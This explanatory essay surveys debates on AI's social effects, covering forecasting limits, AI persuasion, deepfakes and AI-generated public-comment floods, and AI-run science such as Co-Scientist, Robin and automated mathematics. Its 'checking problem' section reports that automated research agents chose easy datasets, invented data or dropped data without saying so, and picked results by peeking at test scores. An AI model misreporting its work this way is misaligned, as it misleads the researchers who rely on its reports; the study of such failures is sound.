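The argument about prediction owes much to the sociologist Matthew Salganik. In an experiment published in 2006, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers split the others into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier listeners in their own world had downloaded each song. The same songs became hits in some worlds and failed in others. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Small early differences grew because people followed earlier listeners' choices, so even perfect information about the songs would not have identified the hits.

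Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues set out the general reasoning in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). It uses a standard formula. Let Y be the outcome, such as a teenager's school marks, X everything the data record about that teenager, and f(X) the system's prediction. The average squared error on new cases then has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

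The first part is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. No algorithm can reduce it, because an algorithm has to give identical records the same prediction. The second part, which better algorithms can reduce, is the learning error, the gap between the system's prediction and the best one possible from those data. If 80 of every 100 units of error are irreducible, halving the learning error cuts the total from 100 to 90.

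In a contest to predict outcomes for families in a long-running study, complex methods barely beat a simple formula, which suggested that the data had missed a great deal. Researchers later interviewed 40 families from the study to find out what was missing. Some causes happen after the last survey, and others are things the surveys didn't ask about, such as a neighbour who helps with homework.

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they call the eight billion problem. To learn how combinations of circumstances affect a life, a system may need examples of so many combinations that there may not be enough people on Earth to provide them.

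Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of reasoning to predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objects that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that by humans they mean people with data, training and tools, including AI. They also accept that the irreducible error changes when better data, such as better polls, become available.

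The other side's best reply builds on that concession. People tell chatbots things that no survey has asked about, so a company with those conversations could have a much richer X. This would help with missing detail, but not with the kind of chance that decided which songs became hits. A campaign can also benefit from poor predictions. The imaginary party's list was wrong for four in five of the voters on it, but using it still quadrupled the number of persuadable voters the party reached.

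The mathematical results of 2026 don't weaken this argument, because a proof doesn't depend on luck. Reports that models match the best human forecasters don't weaken it either, even if leaked answers don't explain the results, because the prediction allows for models doing as well as those forecasters.

### Voters who are hard to move

The evidence that campaigns rarely persuade voters is unusually good. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In each, campaigns had contacted randomly chosen voters, for example in person, by phone or by post. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in US general elections. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments and again found an average effect of zero. Their best guess was that personal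 contact in the last two months before an election persuades about one voter in 800.

"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" estimates that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on which candidate people vote for, with two rare exceptions. Contact long before election day had an effect if researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also succeeded when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had spent heavily on finding the voters who would care about it. The estimate of zero applies to general elections, where voters know the parties and have usually heard plenty already, and persuasion works better in primaries and ballot measures.

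Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people evolved to be wary of what they hear, because they would have stopped listening if communication had mostly harmed them. In his account, people check messages against what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and on their side. When they can't do this, they tend to reject the message. Mercier cites research finding that Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism where it was already common and backfired where it had been rare.

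He also thinks many false beliefs are shallow, meaning that people who profess them seldom act on them. In 2016 many Americans endorsed a rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One man went there with a gun to free them, but others only left one-star reviews.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about tests of AI. In one set of persuasion tests by Google DeepMind, participants risked at most a £20 bonus that would go to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That prediction wouldn't necessarily cover persuading people to vote for another party, because doing so need not be against their interests.

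People who fear AI persuasion can answer that campaign contact is a poor model for it. A canvasser has a short script and meets each voter once. Broockman and Kalla themselves showed in 2016 that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes, built around the voter's own experiences, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Having such conversations with millions of people is too expensive with human canvassers but not with AI. AI could also make it cheaper to find persuadable voters, which one of the exceptions in the 2018 analysis partly depended on.

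Experiments with AI have weakened the broadest version of the claim, that conversation can't change how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that talking with AI shifted people's candidate preferences by several points on a 100-point scale. But the participants had agreed to talk, and the researchers measured stated preferences instead of votes. The results are also consistent with Mercier's account, because the models persuaded largely by offering facts and evidence, which he expects people to respond to.

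Real-world evidence has so far favoured the sceptics. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They also noted that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology had been remarkably accurate, but that those about its social effects were mostly wrong, as he has conceded.

Mercier's account does allow for the assistant that Barnes describes. People trust sources that have proved competent and seem to be on their side, and an AI that has given someone good advice every day for a year would meet both conditions.

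## The view that ordinary AI use will weaken institutions first

Amodei and Kokotajlo expect large effects from AI that is far more capable than people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the technology will slow those effects. Other writers, mostly social scientists and lawyers, worry about AI that is merely cheap and passable. They argue that it can do serious damage if enough people use it to write papers, fake photographs or decide insurance claims. The harm would build up from many small uses, as people stop doing things for themselves or stop believing what they see.

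### Producing more and understanding less

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, apply this argument to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They analysed recent papers about AI's potential in research and found that scientists imagine four roles for it. In each role, AI can create an "illusion of understanding", a mistaken belief about how much one understands.

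- An Oracle searches and summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses. Its users may mistake access to knowledge for knowledge. In experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations went on to overestimate what they themselves knew.
- A Surrogate supplies data that are slow or expensive to collect, for instance by answering a questionnaire in place of human participants. Researchers may believe it can represent everyone, although its answers depend on its training data and its developers' choices.
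- A Quant analyses data that are too large or complex for people. Suppose a model predicts with 97% accuracy which samples of a wheat fungus will resist a fungicide. A biologist may think she now knows why they resist, when the model has only learned which regions the resistant samples come from.
- An Arbiter judges papers and grant proposals, or predicts which findings other teams could reproduce. Its scores look free of favouritism, so editors may forget that people chose the training examples and decided what counts as quality.

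Messeri and Crockett think scientists are especially likely to trust AI. Earlier experiments found that people trust AI more when a task seems objective or is difficult, and when they have too much to do. All three conditions are common in research.

They also describe an illusion that affects whole fields, in which scientists may mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses there are. If AI makes some kinds of study much cheaper, researchers will do more of those and fewer of the others. When online studies became popular, for example, social scientists relied more on what people said about themselves and less on observing their behaviour. A field that narrows in this way is like a farm with a single crop, which is efficient but can lose everything to one pest. The four roles also reinforce one another, because faster research produces more papers for Arbiters to judge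 and Oracles to summarise.

Messeri and Crockett expect the risks to persist as AI tools improve, and perhaps to grow as people come to treat the tools as colleagues. Even a correct result can leave people without understanding. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check every step of a very long proof without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true.

The argument is weakest where it applies findings from psychology experiments to working scientists. Many participants in those experiments were students or internet users, and Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise protects against the illusions. They also accept that some uses carry little risk, such as having AI write code that a scientist could have written alone. Their warning about whole fields is harder to dismiss, since research could narrow even if every scientist used AI competently, though it would take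 measurement to show whether it has.

### Denying what is true

Fakes can do harm even when they fool nobody. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron describe a "liar's dividend", which means that a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist.

Fakes do not have to be good to deceive people. Chesney and Citron give the example of Emma González, who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Someone altered a picture of her tearing up a shooting target so that she appeared to be tearing up the US Constitution. The fake was poor and the original was easy to find, but many people still believed it.

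In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal over insensitive or embarrassing remarks by a politician who was no longer active. In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned them to see either no response from the politician or a false claim that the story was misinformation. Some versions of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others blamed political opponents.

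The lie raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations when used against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw the lie. Opposition softened even among supporters of the opposing party. The lie had a detectable effect against video in only one of four comparisons. In separate work, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can remove the benefit to the politician.

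It is less clear that awareness of fakes causes this effect. In the remaining experiment, the researchers compared the lie with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The lie did better than the apology, but its small advantage over the plain denial could have been due to chance. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so the dividend may be no larger than it used to be. But Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also have become more believable.

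Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. They showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, a US state politician slurring a speech and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

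However, an apology confirms the drunkenness, which probably lowers the rating by itself. The researchers attribute only about a sixth of the difference to greater doubt about the video. The experiment therefore shows that lying can be better for a politician than confessing, but it provides little evidence of how much deepfakes have added to that advantage.

People's doubts about video may have grown since these experiments. In the first experiment by Schiff and colleagues, in February 2021, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. When the researchers repeated it in November 2022, 8% had never heard of them.

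### Expertise, decisions and human ties

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, make the broadest version of the argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", even when people use them as their designers intended. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a whole field, such as medicine or journalism. A hospital is an organisation that puts the norms of medicine into practice.

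Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages expertise first. Suppose a law firm gives AI the research it used to give to trainees. The firm saves money, but the trainees no longer learn to do the work or to recognise when someone has done it badly. Hartzog and Silbey think the firm loses even when the AI is right, because its staff become less skilled and less valued. When the AI is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistake.

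AI can make decisions worse by hiding the rules behind them. When an insurer lets AI choose which medical bills to cover, patients may learn only that their costs have risen. They cannot easily challenge a rule they can't see, and the insurer's staff have fewer chances to notice if it is unfair. Officials who act on AI predictions about individuals can create the same problem.

Hartzog and Silbey add that people sometimes refuse to follow a bad rule. Stanislav Petrov, who was monitoring a Soviet early-warning system, disobeyed orders by not alerting his superiors when it reported an American missile launch. The report turned out to be an error. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an AI system would have no reason to challenge its superiors, because it has nothing at stake. Davidson fears AI-enabled coups for a similar reason, since people can refuse orders and their AI replacements might not.

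Their last concern is the relationships that hold an institution together. People who take their questions to a flattering chatbot get less practice at handling disagreement with colleagues. AI can also damage respect at work. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the recipients, 54% saw the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy.

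These examples make the mechanisms plausible but fall well short of showing that institutions will die, because harms such as resentment over a bad memo are much smaller than the collapse of a profession. Hartzog and Silbey discuss proposals for safer use, such as keeping a named person accountable and making sure that staff can check the system's work, but reply that people under pressure to save time or money will take shortcuts. That is often true, but the pressure comes from managers and budgets, which can change.

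They also argue that AI rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. But the rest of their case doesn't depend on this claim, and more capable AI could even strengthen that case, because the imaginary law firm would have less reason to train anyone.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work (the abstract of his response appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). Real universities, courts and newspapers often fall short of that ideal. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect advice from AI and no advice at all.

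Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, considers another objection, that newspapers survived the change from typesetting machines to computers and that institutions often benefit from new technology. He accepts this but thinks it doesn't address the strength of Hartzog and Silbey's paper, its attention to the roles and relationships inside institutions.

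Horwitz himself questions whether AI is the cause. Public trust in institutions had been falling for years, and staff had begun to disregard hierarchy before AI was widespread. He suggests that AI may be an "accelerant" of a decline already under way. If so, a further fall in trust would be poor evidence that AI was responsible, because trust might have fallen anyway.

### When writing becomes almost free

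Many institutions have relied on effort to limit how much they receive. A letter to a regulator used to take someone an evening, so a thousand letters suggested that many people cared. Scientific journals could consider every manuscript partly because each took months to produce. Going to court takes time and often a lawyer's fee, which deters people with weak cases but also some with strong cases and little money.

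AI can now draft a passable letter, paper or legal claim in minutes, but an official, reviewer or judge still has to read it. If reading a court filing takes half an hour, 1,000 extra filings take 500 hours to read, even if all are worthless.

In June 2025, for example, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted on a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten public comments, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. This proposal drew more than 20,000 opposing comments, and the board rejected it by seven votes to five.

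The Los Angeles Times later found that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that describes its product as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant with ties to industry had hired the company.

The agency already doubted the messages. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that the agency's own executive director had received an email thanking him for his "opposition". Staff examined the emails' language and metadata, then contacted about 175 of the senders. Planning Magazine reports that only five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. State lawmakers have since asked for an investigation, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

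Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and the agency did not definitively conclude that AI had written the comments. The Los Angeles Times said the flood of comments had "almost certainly" influenced the board, which is plausible but unproven. One changed vote would have produced a tie. The damage to the consultation is clearer, because the agency could no longer tell how many residents really opposed the proposal.

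### Whether institutions can adapt

The best objection to this view is that institutions have coped with large increases in the amount of content they receive before. Printing, photocopied form letters and email all made it easier to send more than anyone could read. Email survived spam because providers learned to filter it, and AI can sort text far better than early spam filters could.

An agency could use AI to group 20,000 comments by argument, so that a repeated point counts only once. It could then judge each argument on its merits and use a random survey to find out how many residents agree. Sending thousands of copies of a comment would then achieve very little.

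Filtering out the false messages themselves is harder. Suppose an agency receives messages from 1,000 real residents and 19,000 invented ones. A filter catches 95% of the false messages but also rejects 5% of the real ones. The agency is left with 950 of each, and 50 real residents have had their messages rejected. A filter that detects AI writing could also reject sincere opinions, because residents may use AI to express them. Checking that a real person sent each message would be more useful, and the South Coast agency is considering requiring this. But such checks bring back some of the effort that AI removed, and may discourage people who have something worth saying.

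The reply is stronger for consultations than for courts, because an agency can change what it counts, while a court must decide each person's case individually. Journals could save reviewers' time by using AI to screen papers, but this would give AI the role of Arbiter that worries Messeri and Crockett.

### Where to look for early signs

Amodei and Kokotajlo look for early signs in the most advanced models, such as whether they can make discoveries or build their own successors. Narayanan and Kapoor pay more attention to how quickly organisations adopt AI and what still slows them down. If Hartzog, Silbey and the others are right, trouble should appear in ordinary institutions while people are using ordinary models. For example, journals and courts might have longer backlogs, or trainees might become unable to do their jobs without AI.

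On this view, slow adoption protects institutions less. Somebody else hired the software company that flooded the South Coast agency with comments, so the agency would have been affected whether or not it used AI itself. An institution that takes decades to change its procedures may avoid a hasty reorganisation but still be exposed to outsiders who use AI against it.

The view would be much less convincing if journals, agencies and courts handled far more submissions without longer delays or worse decisions, and if people who trained with AI could still do the work themselves and catch the AI's mistakes.

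## Whether AI can design and run experiments and so speed up discovery

How much AI speeds up research depends on which steps of a project it can take over and how long the other steps take. Its results also have to be right, and checking them can take longer than producing them.

### Adam and Eve

Machines tested their own hypotheses long before large language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two "robot scientists" that King and colleagues built. One, Adam, the subject of papers in 2004 and 2009, studied what individual genes do in baker's yeast. It stored known biology and rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and adjusted the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through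 such cycles.

Eve, which followed in 2015, searched for drugs by screening chemical compounds, learning from the results which others were likely to work, and testing those next. It focused less than Adam on rival explanations and more on searching efficiently, and King regards it as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. Both machines worked in narrow areas. Newer systems use language models, which can read about any subject, so they can propose hypotheses in fields that nobody has written out in logic.

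### One turn of the loop

In the example of the wheat fungus that no longer responds to a fungicide, a model reads the literature and proposes four explanations. The fungus may pump the chemical out, stop it from entering, break it down inside the cell, or have changed the protein that the chemical targets. Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of 25%.

The system then has to choose an experiment. One standard method is to pick the experiment with the highest expected information, which is the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty on average. Uncertainty, H, is measured in bits:

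H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of explanation i. Four equally likely explanations give 2 bits of uncertainty, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information from an experiment is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty afterwards, weighting each possible result by its probability.

Suppose the laboratory can either delete the gene for the pump or add fungicide with a chemical label and measure how much of the label stays in the cells. If the two experiments cost the same, the label test should come first because its expected information is higher. It can't identify the cause by itself, but it always narrows the four explanations to two, which gives 1 bit of information. Little label stays inside if the fungus pumps the chemical out or blocks it, and plenty stays inside in the other two cases. Deleting the gene would show that the pump was the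 cause if the fungus became vulnerable again, but there is only a one in four chance of that result. Otherwise three explanations remain, with 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information is 2 − (¾ × 1.58), or about 0.8 bits.

Next, robots carry out the work. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent operate laboratory machines only through commands that engineers have already reviewed, such as dispensing a given volume. The software checks that each command exists and that its values are within the allowed range. The agent can choose the experiment, but it can't rewrite a machine's control code during the experiment.

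Suppose little of the label stays inside the cells, which leaves two explanations, the pump and blocked entry, at 50% each. The robots then grow a strain that lacks the pump gene in the presence of fungicide, and it dies. The analysis has to allow for the chance that the gene edit itself weakened the strain. If the strain would die 90% of the time when the pump is the cause and 20% of the time when it isn't, the probability of the pump explanation rises from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The system uses this result to plan the next experiment, which might be to grow the edited strain without fungicide.

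*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this general kind run on real equipment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Agents built on Claude Code studied films of tiny particles whose arrangement varies from place to place. The agents fired X-rays at one spot and analysed the resulting pattern. A statistical model then estimated what the unmeasured spots would look like and how uncertain each estimate was, and used these estimates to pick the next spot. The loop ran in three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours.

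One scientist set the goals and changed them along the way, for example from finding the strongest signal to finding the edge of a region. The language models set up and supervised established scientific software, which chose the measurements. In each session, 59 to 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI.

### New uses for old drugs

Few laboratories have robots that can run any experiment a model might suggest, so the best-known recent systems leave the physical work to people. *Nature* published papers on two of them in May 2026, and both were used to look for new uses for existing drugs.

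*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rewrite the best ones. The agents rank the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs, with a rating system like the one used in chess. A scientist sets the goal and can step in at any time.

Cancer specialists received Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose five to test. Three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of these, the melanoma drug binimetinib, worked at very low doses in three of four leukaemia cell lines. But it had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients who had received many earlier treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it at the start of treatment instead, but laboratory tests on cells cannot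 establish whether that would help patients.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved growth in one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while halving growth in non-cancerous cells took 180 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues present this 18-fold gap as promising. However, two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would harm non-cancerous cells at doses too low to stop those two lines.

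Co-Scientist also proposed three targets for treating liver scarring. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in organoids, which are small lab-grown clusters of human tissue. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, drugs aimed at targets with much more support in the literature failed the same test. This suggests the system did more than repeat popular ideas, but the comparison covers only a few drugs.

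Co-Scientist's most publicised result was an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. Researchers at Imperial College London had already worked this out but had not yet published it. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first among its suggestions after two days, whereas the researchers had needed more than ten years. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers also had to find the question and do the experiments, while Co-Scientist was given a well-posed question and only had to suggest an answer.

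Independent judgements of Co-Scientist's ideas were less striking. Experts ranked its answers to 11 research problems against those of three ordinary models. It came first overall by a small margin, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), where random ranking would average 2.5. The models compared date from early 2025 or before, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

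The other system, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted it with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Its top-ranked idea was to help cells behind the retina clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it listed 30 drugs that might do this.

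People tested five of the top candidates and uploaded the data. Robin analysed the data, found that a drug called Y-27632 worked, and suggested a second set of drugs and a follow-up experiment on gene activity. People tested ten drugs in the second round, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

People therefore did all the physical work and made some of the scientific choices. They replaced the material Robin had proposed for the cells to swallow with fluorescent beads, because the beads were easier to get. Robin wrote outlines rather than full laboratory instructions, and its data analysis relied heavily on prompts written by experts. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", which is true of the main ideas but overstates Robin's role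 in the whole project.

The analysis was the weakest step. Robin calculated that ripasudil had increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while humans who analyzed the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The drug worked by either estimate, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to pay for a trial.

The idea was also less new than it may seem. A paper in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632 helps such cells clear debris, and other researchers had suggested the same family of drugs for a different form of macular degeneration. Robin's contribution was to make the connection and propose ripasudil. FutureHouse has since added tests in human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts through the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody has yet shown that either drug helps patients with the disease.

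The claims about Robin became more modest between the 2025 preprint and the *Nature* paper. The preprint described Robin as automating the "key intellectual steps" of science and finding a new treatment. The *Nature* abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), mentions only hypothesis generation and data analysis, and refers to promising candidates.

### Papers without laboratories

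AI research needs no physical laboratory, so software can carry out every step. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. The system proposes an idea, checks the literature for similar work, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper.

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the AI system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The other two did not score high enough. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. The researchers judged that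 none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

Nobody edited the papers, but people selected the most promising outputs at every stage, so the system's overall success rate was lower than one in three. Typical failures included naive ideas, code that didn't implement the idea correctly and inaccurate citations.

Lu and colleagues also report that newer models write better papers, as judged by an automated reviewer. If so, the system would improve without any redesign. On papers published after its training data ended, the reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. But it was far more lenient, accepting 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas the human reviewers had wrongly accepted 17%. Rising scores from such a reviewer could partly mean that newer models are better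 at writing papers that look convincing.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026), a review of the whole field by US laboratory and industry researchers, found no verified case of an AI making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it by experiment without human help. The systems that reason most independently, such as Robin, need people to run the experiments, while fully automated systems run only computer-based experiments.

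### Why mathematics moved first

By that standard, mathematics has an advantage because it needs no laboratory. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two results from the summer of 2026. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. Claude generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%.

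In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force pushes the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. Human mathematicians had already done much of the preparatory work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach for rougher forces, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used AI to extend it to related equations. In November, Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checkable proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #196*.

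In the slowest trajectory that the UK Government Office for Science published in June 2026, AI is still poor at producing novel insights in 2030. These results show that AI passed that level in mathematics within months.

How much AI can speed up discovery depends mainly on how long it takes to check its ideas. Suppose a system is right once in every 1,000 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt in a minute, it can check all 1,000 in about 17 hours. If each attempt needs two weeks in a laboratory, testing them one after another takes about 38 years. Such a system is therefore very useful in mathematics but nearly useless in parts of biology, unless a laboratory can run many tests at once or the system gets much better at guessing. Fast, automatic checking also helps developers during training, because they can reward a model for every correct answer without paying a person to judge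 it.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, find that in computing, too, the successes that are easiest to trust combine a model with an automatic test. For example, the FunSearch system proposes computer programs, runs each one to test its performance and keeps only those that pass. Even with a formal proof, a person still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the theorem mathematicians had in mind.

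### The checking problem

A polished paper can hide poor research. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested two automated research systems, including the version of the AI Scientist that wrote the workshop paper. The researchers invented a task in which a program has to work out a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, the systems couldn't have memorised the answers.

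In one experiment, two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist, each had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test their methods. Agent Laboratory took over 80% of its choices from the first four on the list. The AI Scientist chose evenly across levels of difficulty at first, but favoured the easy datasets once the researchers showed it the best existing score for each. Both systems sometimes made up artificial data or left out part of the real data without mentioning this in the paper.

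Both systems also chose which experiments to report by looking at their results on the final test, which can make their methods look better than they are. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data or deliberately picked a flattering measure of success, so the faults seem to come from how the systems are built.

An AI auditor looking for these flaws judged correctly in 53.7% of cases when it was given only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and in 81.5% when it was also given the code and a full log of the research. The practical remedy is for developers to publish the logs, but few do. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that the code was public for 83% of them, but the records or random settings needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

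Physical experiments don't remove the problem. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a well-known materials study that needed a published correction. The compounds it had presented as new were new only to the prediction software, and one had been in the training data.

Checking AI-produced research can become the slowest step even when the research is good. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a research field, the relevant papers and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. The experiment is better evidence that checking falls behind than that the work is good, because the researchers chose fields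 they knew and the unchecked part may be worse.

Ordinary users have a milder form of the same problem. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

### How much faster a project can go

A simple formula shows what such bottlenecks do to a whole project. Let p be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. If the project used to take one unit of time, the part without AI still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s. The overall speed-up is therefore:

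speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time that AI speeds up (p) | Overall speed-up if s = 10 | If s = 100 | If that part becomes instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Making AI another ten times faster hardly matters in the first row, where the other steps already take nearly all the time. Moving from the first row to the second matters much more. This is why people who agree about how clever AI will become can still disagree about what it will do for science.

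A drug might take ten years to develop, with four years spent finding and testing it in the laboratory and six on trials in patients. If AI made the laboratory work 100 times faster, that work would take about two weeks, but the drug would still take just over six years, making development about 1.7 times faster overall. Speeding up eight of the ten years by the same factor would make development 4.8 times faster, but those eight years would have to include at least four of the six years of trials. That is hard when a trial has to follow patients for years to see whether they live longer.

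But the formula assumes that the project has the same steps as before, and better choices can change those steps. Suppose only one in ten drugs entering trials works. If better experiments beforehand could screen out five of the nine failures without rejecting the drug that works, a company would need five trials for each working drug instead of ten, and could bring out twice as many drugs with the same number of trials. Each drug would still take six years to get through its trials, so a patient waiting for a particular treatment would wait just as long, but medicine as a whole would advance faster.

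An approved drug can also skip some steps. Doctors already know a good deal about ripasudil's safety in the eye, so a trial for macular degeneration could build on that knowledge.

All this depends on early experiments that predict what will happen in patients, and binimetinib shows how poorly experiments on cells in a dish can predict that. An AI that chooses the most informative test of a cell line will learn a lot about the cell line, but not necessarily about patients. To get round the bottleneck, it would have to find or invent tests that better predict what happens in people, which Amodei expects powerful AI to do. Co-Scientist and Robin have not shown this ability so far, since both relied on kinds of experiment that biologists already use.

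### AI research by AI

The formula seems to allow a larger speedup in AI research, because nearly all of the work happens on computers and AI may be able to speed up a very high share of it. But people still decide what to build, and large experiments need scarce computing power, which holds back even the fictional company in *AI 2027*.

We can't tell how much AI speeds up a company's research just from the share of the work it does. Suppose AI does a quarter of the work instantly. If the rest takes as long as before, the project goes only 1.33 times as fast. It could go faster if people use the time they save on the remaining work, or slower if they have to spend it checking the AI's work. To show the effect, a company would need to report how long comparable projects took before and after it started using AI, and how good the results were.

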